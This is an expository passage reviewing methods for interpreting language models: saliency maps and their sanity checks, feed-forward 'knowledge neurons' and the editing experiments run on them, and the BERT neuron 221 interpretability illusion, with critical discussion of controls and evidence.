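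One account is that a head often has no useful information to copy from other tokens, but its attention weights must still add up to 100%. The first token can receive the unneeded attention because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) adds that attention cannot bring information into the first token from other tokens, because none come before it. Its vector becomes very large, but the values that attention copies from it are unusually small, so attending to it changes little. An ordinary "1" could be the sink, because the sink does not have to be a special beginning-of-string (BOS) token.

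*BOS Summary* (2026) reviews studies that trace sinks to massive activations, which are extremely large numbers in a few positions of a token's vector. (These are entries in the residual stream, not the outputs of feed-forward neurons.)

This explains the first-token factor fairly well. If the first token's vector looks unlike any other vector in the text, we should expect some feed-forward neurons to respond to it alone. Others may fire there to create the massive values, since attention has no other token to take them from. NMF would then probably give these neurons their own factor, because it minimises squared error, and leaving out a single activation of 50 adds as much error as leaving out 2,500 activations of 1. The factor would appear at the start of any text, as it did in the XML example. However, Alammar's analysis came before this research, and he did not check whether the neurons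 in his factor produce massive activations in DistilGPT-2.

The saliency score is harder to explain this way, because gradients and attention weights measure different things. The small values mean that little of the first token's content reaches later tokens, but the first token could still have a large effect by changing how attention is distributed. When researchers remove the first tokens of a long text, the remaining attention weights have to grow to add up to 100%, and the model's performance drops sharply. So a high saliency score might reflect real influence that the first token has because of its position, whether or not it belongs to a list.

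The closest evidence comes from *ADAG* (2026), which traced the activations of feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the BOS token. The researchers suggested that attention sinks were the reason and left the token out of their profiles. This supports a similar explanation for GPT2-XL but does not establish it, because *ADAG* studied a different model and traced neurons instead of output tokens. It is also unclear whether a sink's influence is always empty of content, since *BOS Summary* cites recent work arguing that sinks encode information about the whole input and shape what the model writes.

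We could isolate any effect of the list by comparing the first token's score with first-token scores in ordinary prose, since only the difference could be due to the list. Position also matters in other prompts, such as "William Shakespeare was born in the year", where we would wrongly attribute to the name anything that "William" gained from coming first.

### What the reader has to add

The two methods leave different amounts of work to the reader:

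| | Saliency map | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A token, which already has a name | A group of neurons, which needs a name |
| Choices | Output token and formula | Text, layers and number of factors |
| Other texts | Necessary for claims beyond this output | Necessary for any general name |
| Use by the model | An estimate, which changes to the input can check | No evidence without an intervention |

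Possible names for the first-token factor include "start of list", "start of text" and "attention sink", which fit the counting text equally well. Other texts are evidence against "start of list", but we cannot learn from them whether the model needs these neurons to count. With fewer factors, this pattern might not have had its own.

A saliency map requires much less interpretation than factors do because it shows only that a particular token influenced a particular output. Explaining that influence adds interpretation. Someone who sees that the first token scored highest and concludes that the model "anchors its list there" is proposing a theory about the model's internal workings, which needs as much evidence as the name of a factor.

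Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Gradient × input gives identical maps for both, because it depends only on how the output changes with the input, but the networks' factors could be completely different. Some researchers require any good saliency method to give identical maps for such networks. Morcos and Leavitt, in the NeurIPS 2020 workshop version of *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, were more cautious, noting that such a method is the wrong one for someone who wants to know how the intermediate layers differ.

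### Saliency maps with random weights

Saliency maps can mislead even when the reader adds very little interpretation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed destroying what a network has learned and seeing whether its maps change, as a simple control. If the maps don't change, they can't explain what the network learned.

They worked with image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network that recognizes objects in photographs. Starting with the layer nearest the output, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, until all the weights were random. In a separate test, they randomized only one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They then compared each new map with the original, both by eye and with several measures of similarity, including one that compared how the two maps ranked the pixels.

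Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer, changed when the weights changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture however the weights changed, and so did its combination with GradCAM.

With gradient × input, the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomized many layers. But randomization scrambled the map's plus and minus signs almost at once, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. Someone judging the map by eye could have missed this and taken the output of a largely random network for a real explanation.

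Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images with over 95% accuracy but could only guess on new ones. Their saliency maps of handwritten digits still showed the shapes of the digits. The multiplication makes the digit stand out whatever the network has learned, because the background pixels have the value zero and so their products are zero too. They also showed that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They warned that people may see the highlighted edges as confirmation of what they already expected.

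Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the weight test on text, using a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used integrated gradients, a method related to gradient × input that averages the gradient over a path from a blank input to the real one. After randomization, the maps for images kept much of their original structure, but the maps for text had a median similarity to the originals close to zero.

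This is good news for saliency in language models, but it may not extend to Ecco. Kokhlikyan and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference. Embeddings lack the strong visual structure of images, and positive and negative products cancel when summed for each token. Ecco instead takes the norm of the products, which removes the signs and prevents cancellation. If the gradients were random and equally spread for every token, the norm would on average rise in proportion to the length of the token's embedding, so some tokens would score higher in any network.

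Embedding length probably doesn't explain the result for the repeated "1,", because copies of the same token have the same embedding. The first copy might be an exception, since GPT-2 treats a "1" at the very start of a text as a different token from a "1" after a space. Running the same list through GPT2-XL with random weights would be a quick check. A later section covers the equivalent control for factors, which uses untrained language models.

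Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model and found that the maps changed substantially. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong tokens.

### Recent tests on language models

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested how well saliency scores identify the tokens that matter to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They blanked out tokens at random, with probabilities based on the scores, and measured how much the models' predictions changed. If the scores are accurate, predictions should stay similar when the high-scoring tokens are kept and change substantially when they are removed. Huang and Chan repeated the test with random scores for comparison.

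Huang and Chan first had to correct a flaw in an existing version of this test. A method that gives high scores to many tokens keeps more of the text, so it appears to preserve the predictions better. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and gradient × input kept 19, so the random scores came out ahead, at 0.132 against 0.086. Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text.

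After this correction, gradient × input did better than random scores at finding tokens that preserve the predictions, averaging 0.504 against 0.427 on one model and 0.467 against 0.365 on the other. It was the only method among the top three on both models. It was less reliable at finding tokens whose removal disrupts the predictions, where it beat random scores on one model (0.878 against 0.779) but not on the other (0.493 against 0.499).

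Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need a lot of context or the methods rank the most important tokens wrongly. Their blanked-out inputs also differ from anything the models normally read. Still, the results give reason to be cautious about small differences near the top of a map, such as the gap between 22% for "year" and 14% for "born".

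### Leavitt and Morcos on intuition

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made the general argument against relying on such pictures in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They discussed saliency maps and single-neuron studies together because they thought both had the same weakness. Researchers see a picture or pattern that makes sense, feel that they understand it, and don't test whether they do. They often assume without checking that the method reflects something real about the model and that the examples shown are typical.

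For saliency maps, Leavitt and Morcos relied on the randomization results and experiments with people. If a map explains a model, people who see it should predict the model's behavior better. In a 2017 experiment on questions about images, the maps did not improve people's predictions. A 2020 study found only a weak improvement.

A neuron is selective if it responds more strongly to one class of input, such as pictures of cats, than to others. Selective neurons are easy to name, so people tend to assume that they are important. Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed neurons from image networks one at a time and found that the selective ones mattered no more than ones that were hard to interpret, and perhaps less. In a network trained to predict text, a well-known "sentiment neuron" seemed to track whether a review was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed it, the network's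 ability to detect sentiment hardly changed.

Removing a neuron from a trained network is an imperfect test of whether networks need such neurons, because the network learned its other weights with that neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. These networks worked well without selectivity, and some performed better. This is stronger evidence than removing neurons that networks do not need selective ones, although a network trained without the penalty may still use those it has.

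Their evidence is mixed. They cite a language study by Dalvi and colleagues (2019), in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. The more recent work on verb agreement in Llama, where about 200 neurons were enough, also suggests that individual neurons can matter a great deal for a particular task. Their case for testing intuitions is therefore stronger than their case for moving away from single neurons.

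Alammar accepted the main point and, citing Leavitt and Morcos, advised researchers to use visualisations as a starting point for testable and falsifiable hypotheses.

Leavitt and Morcos showed how to do this by improving a hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because they might exist without doing anything. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them will reduce accuracy. The strongest version predicts which inputs will be affected and by how much, and compares this with the effect of removing a direction spread over many neurons.

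The idea that DistilGPT-2 anchors its lists could go through the same stages. Finding a factor that fires on the first token shows only that the pattern exists. A stronger hypothesis is that replacing the first-token activations of the factor's neurons with their averages damages counting more than it damages ordinary prose, and damages counting more than the same change to an equally active random group of neurons would. If the replacement damaged counting and prose equally, the neurons would matter to the model, but "start of list" would be the wrong name for the factor.

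## Human names for feed-forward memories and "knowledge neurons"

Alammar named groups of neurons from their activity on single short texts. Geva and colleagues had a broader basis for names because they searched a model's whole training set for the texts on which individual neurons fired most. They described feed-forward neurons in general as memories. Other researchers soon made a stronger claim about some of these neurons, calling them "knowledge neurons".

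### Keys and values

A key-value memory stores entries that each have a key and a value. It compares a query with the keys and returns the value of any entry whose key matches. In a neural network, every key matches the query to some degree, and the output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by how well its key matches.

Geva and colleagues pointed out that a feed-forward layer has almost the same form as earlier neural memories. A neuron's input weights act as the key, its output vector as the value, and its activation as the strength of the match. The only difference is that a feed-forward layer does not scale the strengths to add up to 100%. In their illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value strongly favours "while" as the next word. Such a neuron would hold a small rule for continuing phrases like "she stayed for a".

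A layer with random weights also has keys and values, so having them doesn't guarantee that a neuron follows a rule anyone can describe. Neurons are still more likely to be meaningful than other directions, because a nonlinear function such as ReLU acts on each one separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* considers a layer without such a function, which computes x W₁ W₂. Rotating the intermediate numbers with a matrix O and then undoing the rotation gives x W₁ O O⁻¹ W₂, which is the same output, so the individual numbers in that layer have no special status. With ReLU, a rotation before the function would change the output. Only experiments can establish whether single neurons are meaningful.

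### The annotation study

The experiments used the 16-layer model introduced earlier, which has 247 million parameters and was trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Geva and colleagues picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, for a total of 160 out of 65,536. For each neuron, they computed its activation on every prefix of every training sentence and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. ("I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".)

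Graduate students in natural language processing read these prefixes, with one student assigned to each neuron. They had to find patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, describe them, and classify them as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (a shared topic). They found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Some examples:

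| Layer | Pattern | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Both |
| 10 | Something is part of something else | Semantic |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | Semantic |
| 16 | Television shows | Semantic |

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominated layers 10 to 16. A second test, which did not depend on the students' judgment, supported this. For 1,600 neurons, the researchers removed one token at a time from each neuron's top 50 prefixes. Removing the last token generally changed the activation more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers, as we would expect if neurons there depend less on the exact final word.

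One fully annotated neuron, from layer 5, illustrates the judgment the labels required. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end with "press". The word refers to pushing a button in some of them, to journalists in others, and to a wrestling move in one. The student also identified a semantic pattern, "press/news related", in four prefixes, counting "Groening told the press" as an example but not a prefix ending "told gaming press". Three prefixes fitted neither pattern. Two of those end with "switched", but a pattern needed at least three prefixes. "Ends with 'press'" describes most of the list well, but a different student might have chosen different prefixes for the second pattern.

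Geva and colleagues did not run a control with random prefixes or random directions. They argued that three matching prefixes would be unlikely if the sentences were drawn at random, which is true of rare patterns. If a pattern occurs in 1% of all prefixes, the chance of finding it at least three times in 25 random prefixes is about 0.2%. For a pattern that occurs in 5% of prefixes, such as a common final word or a broad topic, the chance is about 13%. The students could also choose any pattern, which made them more likely to find one by chance.

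Random directions would be a stricter control, because texts that score highly in the same direction may resemble each other even if the direction has no role in the model (see the discussion of BERT neuron 221). Without that control, we know the students could describe what the top texts had in common, but not whether neurons are easier to describe than arbitrary combinations of neurons.

The labels also describe only the 25 prefixes, out of roughly 100 million, that activate each neuron most strongly, so they give little information about texts on which it fires moderately. Even those 25 contain an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a one-phrase label would often omit something.

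*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders and reaches the conclusion in its title. If that conclusion holds, it would be a reason to study the neurons a model already has before training another network to replace them.

### From the pattern to the next word

If feed-forward neurons act as memories, a neuron's output vector should favour words that tend to follow the pattern that activates the neuron. Geva and colleagues used each output vector to rank the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens, then compared the top-ranked token with the one that followed the neuron's highest-scoring training prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%.

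They compared this with a rate of 0.0004% for picking a token at random. That baseline is too easy to beat because some words are far more common than others. "The" makes up roughly 5% of words in English text, so answering "the" for every neuron might do about as well as the output vectors did. A fairer comparison would pair each neuron's prefix with the output vector of another neuron in the same layer.

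The match was better for output vectors that strongly promoted one word. Of the 100 vectors that did this most strongly, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and for 46 the promoted word followed at least one of the neuron's top 50 prefixes. One neuron promoted "part", which followed 92% of its top 50 prefixes, as in "owing in large part". A single label can describe both what this neuron responds to and what it promotes. Another neuron promoted "jail", which followed only 4% of its prefixes. Such a neuron needs separate descriptions of its input and output, as do most neurons in the lower layers.

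### Composition within a layer

Labelling neurons one at a time is also limited because, in at least about 68% of passages, a layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. A match with any of the 4,096 neurons would have counted, even one that was inactive on the passage.

In the exceptions, where at least one neuron's prediction matched the layer's, the predicted word was a very common one such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the input had fewer than five tokens 43% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggested that single neurons may handle very common patterns by themselves.

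The layer's output is then added to the residual stream, and the top word after the addition often differs from the top word in the layer's output. Usually the word that ranked first in the residual stream before the addition stayed first. When the top word did change, the new one was rarely the layer's top word. More often it was a compromise that ranked first in neither the layer's output nor the residual stream. In 100 such cases from the last layer, the top word changed to an unrelated one in 66 (for example, from "people" to "same") and to a related one in 34 (for example, from "later" to "earlier").

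We could not work out what the layer predicts from a list of every neuron's top word, even if the list were complete and accurate. We would also need the neurons' activations and each neuron's effect on all the words it ranks lower.

The 68% is not evidence that neurons work together to build concepts, because the top word of a sum of hundreds of random vectors would also usually differ from the top word of each vector. To show that neurons have compositional roles, we would have to identify a group that produces a particular concept and check that the concept is lost when members of the group are missing.

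### How Dai and colleagues found "knowledge neurons"

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, extended the memory account from patterns of words to facts. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. BERT fills in blanks, so they could test it on a fact by checking whether it completed "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin". Their data covered 27,738 facts and 34 types of relation, such as "capital" or "place of birth", with an average of almost nine wordings per relation.

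To find the neurons behind an answer, they used integrated gradients, which the previous section mentioned as a way to score input tokens. Here it scores neurons:

Attr(w_i) = w̄_i ∫₀¹ ∂P(α w̄_i)/∂w_i dα

In this formula, w̄_i is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is set to w. The calculation raises the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measures the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the normal activation.

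A single gradient can miss an important neuron, which is why the method uses many steps. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" rises from 20% to 60% as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 60% up to the neuron's normal activation of 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient × activation would give the neuron a score of zero. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.2, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

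That is exactly the difference between the probabilities at 2 and at 0. The same is true in general, because integrating a rate of change gives the total change:

Attr(w_i) = P(w̄_i) − P(0)

The score is therefore how much the answer's probability would fall if this one neuron were set to zero, apart from the small error caused by using 20 steps. It measures the neuron's influence on the answer but not the reason for it, so a neuron could score highly because it helps BERT predict a city, a proper noun or any noun.

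Dai and colleagues recognised this problem and added a filter. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the ones that appeared in most of the prompts for the same fact, reasoning that different wordings share the fact but not their grammar or vocabulary. They started with a threshold of 70% of the prompts and adjusted it for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average was 4.13. The number is small partly because of this procedure, so it can't by itself show that BERT concentrates facts in a few neurons.

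Different wordings of a fact also call for the same kind of answer. Every prompt asking for Ireland's capital calls for a city, so a neuron that promotes city names in general could pass the filter. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, about 30% of each fact's total, while facts with different relations shared only 0.09. So at least some "knowledge neurons" seem to be tied more to a relation, or a kind of answer, than to a single fact.

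### Suppressing, amplifying and editing them

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also chose neurons by how strongly they fired instead of by their scores. Setting these to zero lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

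These changes are relative, so a fall of 29% takes a probability of 60% to about 43%, which could still be the highest. The suppression result also follows partly from how the researchers chose the neurons, since they picked ones whose removal would lower the probability. Doubling is a more independent test, because the selection scores depend only on activations between zero and the normal value. Both results show that the chosen neurons have more influence than neurons that are merely active, but not whether that influence is specific to the fact.

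A test on new texts came closer to answering that question. The researchers collected texts from the web that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and blanked out the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts chosen only because they mentioned Ireland and −0.018 on random texts. The two neurons for Dublin averaged 6.36 on a sentence that called the city "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but −0.30 on one about enjoying the "Dublin experience".

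This is good evidence that the neurons respond to more than the original prompts. But the blank replaced the answer in the first group of texts and a random word in the second. Neurons that fire whenever BERT has to predict a place name would produce a similar difference. A comparison with sentences about the capital of France in which "Paris" had been blanked out would be more informative.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts in BERT by editing the neurons' output vectors. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited the same number of random neurons. However, this edit makes any active neuron promote the new answer, even if the neuron had nothing to do with the old one. Many random neurons may have failed only because they were inactive on the prompt,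 so equally active neurons would be a better control.

The most specific result in "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" came from erasing whole relations. The researchers set to zero the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for a relation, then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the correct answers less likely. Erasing the neurons for places of birth raised perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996 for that relation and by only 1.1% for other relations. Erasing those for places of work affected other relations more, raising perplexity by 141.2% for places of work and 10.1% for the others. This supports a name such as "birthplace neurons" better than a separate name for each person's birthplace.

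### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, asked whether the method would also find neurons for something other than factual knowledge. They chose grammatical agreement, as in "Carl cures those horses", where "that horses" would be wrong.

One neuron in BERT had high scores for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Separate searches for each combination of a determiner and a noun found the plural neuron for every combination with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of combinations with "that". Neither neuron appeared for determiners of the opposite number.

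Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely. The plural words affected included some that had not been used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several", so "plural" was a better label than a list of the original words. But "scattered" also became less likely, and it occurs mostly, but not only, with plural nouns (one can write "scattered rioting"). The neuron seems to reflect which words usually occur together, so "promotes words that tend to come before plural nouns" would be a more accurate label than "plural".

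The grammar neurons were also in the same upper layers as the fact neurons, and Niu and colleagues obtained similar values for both on three measures of how concentrated the scores were. We should expect some of this similarity, because the procedure adjusts its threshold until it finds between two and five neurons. Still, the results make it hard to argue that finding a few influential neurons indicates factual knowledge in particular.

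Editing the neurons rarely changed what BERT preferred. On the most affected set of sentences, BERT chose the correct determiner 94.8% of the time after the edit, down from 100%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cited results from other models, where the method produced the desired new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. They concluded that the neurons contain a lot of information about the answer but that the rest of the network determines the output.

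### Is an editable association knowledge?

Rank-one model editing (ROME), a stronger editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the weights of a feed-forward layer near the middle of the model. On the relations that Niu and colleagues tested, it changed the answer to the original prompt at least 96% of the time.

They then checked whether the change carried over to other wordings of the same fact. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when a text began with Ottawa, the model still called that city the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. In systematic tests, edits succeeded much less often on reversed statements and synonyms than on the original prompts. An edit to grammar was equally narrow, changing "are" to "is" after "the authors"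 but not after "the pilots".

Niu and colleagues argued that someone who knows a fact should be able to recognise it in a different form. The edits did not meet this standard, so they proposed calling what feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns". The dispute is partly about what "knowledge" means. Some of these neurons contribute to knowledge if it means a reliable tendency to produce the right word after certain prompts. But if knowledge requires consistency across different statements of the same fact, changing a few neurons does not appear to control it.

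The edits are better evidence about the editing methods than about the original model. BERT or GPT-2 may store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. That would be inefficient, but it would explain why editing one leaves the other intact, even if the original model answers correctly in both directions.

Redundancy might also explain the weak effects of suppression. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* that different neurons can store the same fact, and called such neurons degenerate. If several sets of neurons support the same answer, removing one set will often change little. But this explanation makes the original claim harder to test, because a weak effect could mean either that the neurons don't store the fact or that others store it too. A convincing defence would have to predict which other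 neurons will compensate and show that removing them all makes the model lose the fact.

*Knowledge Localization* (2024) revised the theory. The researchers considered the idea of a fixed set of neurons for each fact too rigid, and objected that it ignored attention. They proposed "query localization", in which the neurons depend on the particular question and attention helps select them. A fact-editing method based on this idea performed better than earlier ones. If they are right, even an accurate label such as "the neurons for Dublin" would be incomplete unless it included the wording of the question.

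### Storage and access in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much individual neurons matter for facts, and about what they do. *Darkness Visible* (2026) most directly disputes the name "knowledge neurons". It applied the method of Dai and colleagues to 20 prompts, in one layer of 3,072 neurons, and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of these belonged to a group of 27 that the study had already identified as controlling the flow of information, about forty times as many as expected by chance. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the prompts had answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au" (the symbol for gold).

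Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, while removing attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. According to the study, these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", while the facts arrive through attention, so the neurons can change the output a lot without storing the facts.

The increase is surprising, because a high positive score in the original formula means that removing the neuron lowers the probability. The increase would have to come from interactions between the 20 neurons or from a difference in how the study computed the scores. The experiment was also small and selected neurons differently. Dai and colleagues kept about four neurons that recurred across wordings of the same fact, and found almost no overlap between unrelated facts. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that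 a high score can be unrelated to storage, but weaker evidence that none of the original neurons stored anything.

Studies also disagree about where in a model facts are recalled. In BERT, most of the knowledge neurons were in the upper layers. *ACE* (2025) traced the recall of facts in two text-generating models, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, and found relatively little activity in the final layers, which seemed mainly to produce the output. Before those layers, attention activated progressively deeper feed-forward layers, and the activity was spread over shallower layers in GPT-J than in Qwen3-8B. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes the position in its title that no single place or continuous stretch of layers is responsible. Barez and colleagues treat finding an influential component as a starting point, because the component may be only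 a small part of the mechanism.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), however, found single neurons with surprisingly specific effects. It searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons associated with each of 200 popular entities, such as well-known people. For many of these entities, suppressing a few neurons in the early layers damaged the model's recall of facts about that entity, and activating just one often steered the model towards the right facts. The paper compared these "entity cells" to the grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

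Testing both suppression and activation gives stronger evidence than testing suppression alone. The evidence also supports a more modest name than "knowledge neuron", because a neuron that identifies a person may be needed to recall their birthplace and profession without storing either. The researchers therefore describe the neurons as access points for facts. The 200 entities were chosen for their popularity, so it remains unknown whether less famous people have entity cells.

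## BERT neuron 221 and its changing meaning

Geva and colleagues searched for each neuron's strongest texts in a single source, Wikipedia. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a similar search on several sources and found that the same neuron can seem to mean something different in each. Their main example is neuron 221 in BERT's final layer:

| Source | Sentences with the highest activations | Possible label |
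|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears | Song titles |
| Wikipedia passages | Sentences that open with a date and go on to a football stadium, an air battle or a record contract | Dated historical events |
| Novels | Characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat | Taking out an object |

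Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't name the third pattern, so the last label is only a suggestion. All three searches used the same model. Someone who had read only the Quora questions would have had little reason to doubt the label "song titles". Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, because a pattern that looks consistent in one dataset can disappear in another.

### The annotation experiment

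The experiment used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 randomly chosen Wikipedia texts, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

BERT places a marker at the start of every input, and researchers often use the final layer's vector at this marker as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of the vector's 768 numbers a neuron, but they are coordinates of a sentence vector, not feed-forward neurons. "Neuron 221" is one of these coordinates and has one value per sentence.

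For each coordinate they studied, the researchers sorted the sentences of a dataset by that coordinate's value and took the top ten. They did the same for random directions, scoring each sentence by multiplying the 768 numbers representing it by 768 random weights and adding up the results. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random.

Two annotators read each set and looked for a property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were chosen for their high activations or at random.

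| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinate ("neuron") | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| A random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns in the first two rows were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 5.1 for the random draws.

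Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. It is unclear how many neurons this average covers, because reading four sets for each of 25 neurons would take 100 sets, but their counts for the four datasets add up to only 25.

### Random directions as a control

The random draws test whether annotators would find a pattern in any ten sentences. Usually at least one of the two annotators found none, so the sentences with the highest activations do tend to have something in common.

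A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 coordinates, and nothing in BERT's training singled it out. Annotators still found patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as for neurons. A clear pattern in neuron 221's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, since a random direction would probably have produced one too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites this result as a reason to treat such patterns as weak evidence for superposition or any other particular mechanism.

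Both kinds of direction differ from random draws, since chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 80% and 14%. But the samples are too small to show that coordinates and random directions are equally easy to label. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 19 percentage points in favour of coordinates to 22 points in favour of random directions. Results for single datasets are even less certain because each condition has only 5 to 12 sets. On Quora, for example, both annotators found patterns for three of five coordinates and all ten random directions.

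We also can't assume that feed-forward neurons would do as badly. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that residual-stream coordinates lack the nonlinear function that makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful. Consistent with this, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found these coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. A fair test would compare feed-forward neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same feed-forward layer.

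### Three causes of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes: narrow datasets, the clustering of similar sentences, and annotator error. An invented example with two coordinates instead of 768 shows how the first two work together. Suppose that each dataset covers three topics and that the sentences on each topic lie close to one point:

| Dataset | Topic | Position | First coordinate | Random direction (0.6, 0.8) |
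|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Songs | (5, 1) | 5 | 3.8 |
| Quora | Careers | (3, 2) | 3 | 3.4 |
| Quora | Maths | (1, 5) | 1 | 4.6 |
| Wikipedia | Dated events | (5, −5) | 5 | −1.0 |
| Wikipedia | Chemistry | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia | Towns | (1, −3) | 1 | −1.8 |

If we sort the Quora sentences by the first coordinate, the top ten are all about songs. On Wikipedia, they are all about dated events. Sorting by the random direction gives equally coherent lists, with maths questions on Quora and chemistry on Wikipedia. Neither direction stands for any of these topics. The lists look meaningful because sentences close together in the space are about the same thing, and whichever cluster lies furthest along a direction fills the top ten. The lists differ between datasets because each dataset occupies its own region, so a different cluster lies furthest along the direction.

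BERT's sentence vectors have both properties to some extent. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector.

To test for clustering, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar the top ten sentences were to each other, and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space. They scored the overlap between the two sets of similarities from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. This difference is unlikely to be chance overall (p = 0.0004), although it is not significant at the 5% level in the two Wikipedia datasets. They concluded that the patterns come mainly from clustering. However, both scores are close to zero, so even the top sentences with a pattern were usually much less alike than nearest neighbours are. Clustering probably contributes to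 the patterns, but the scores don't show that it is the main cause.

A few unusual sentences also appear in many lists. In the Quora data, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. The 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. A label such as "song lyrics" could therefore describe the top sentences of many coordinates without distinguishing between those coordinates. These outliers don't explain the whole illusion, which persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

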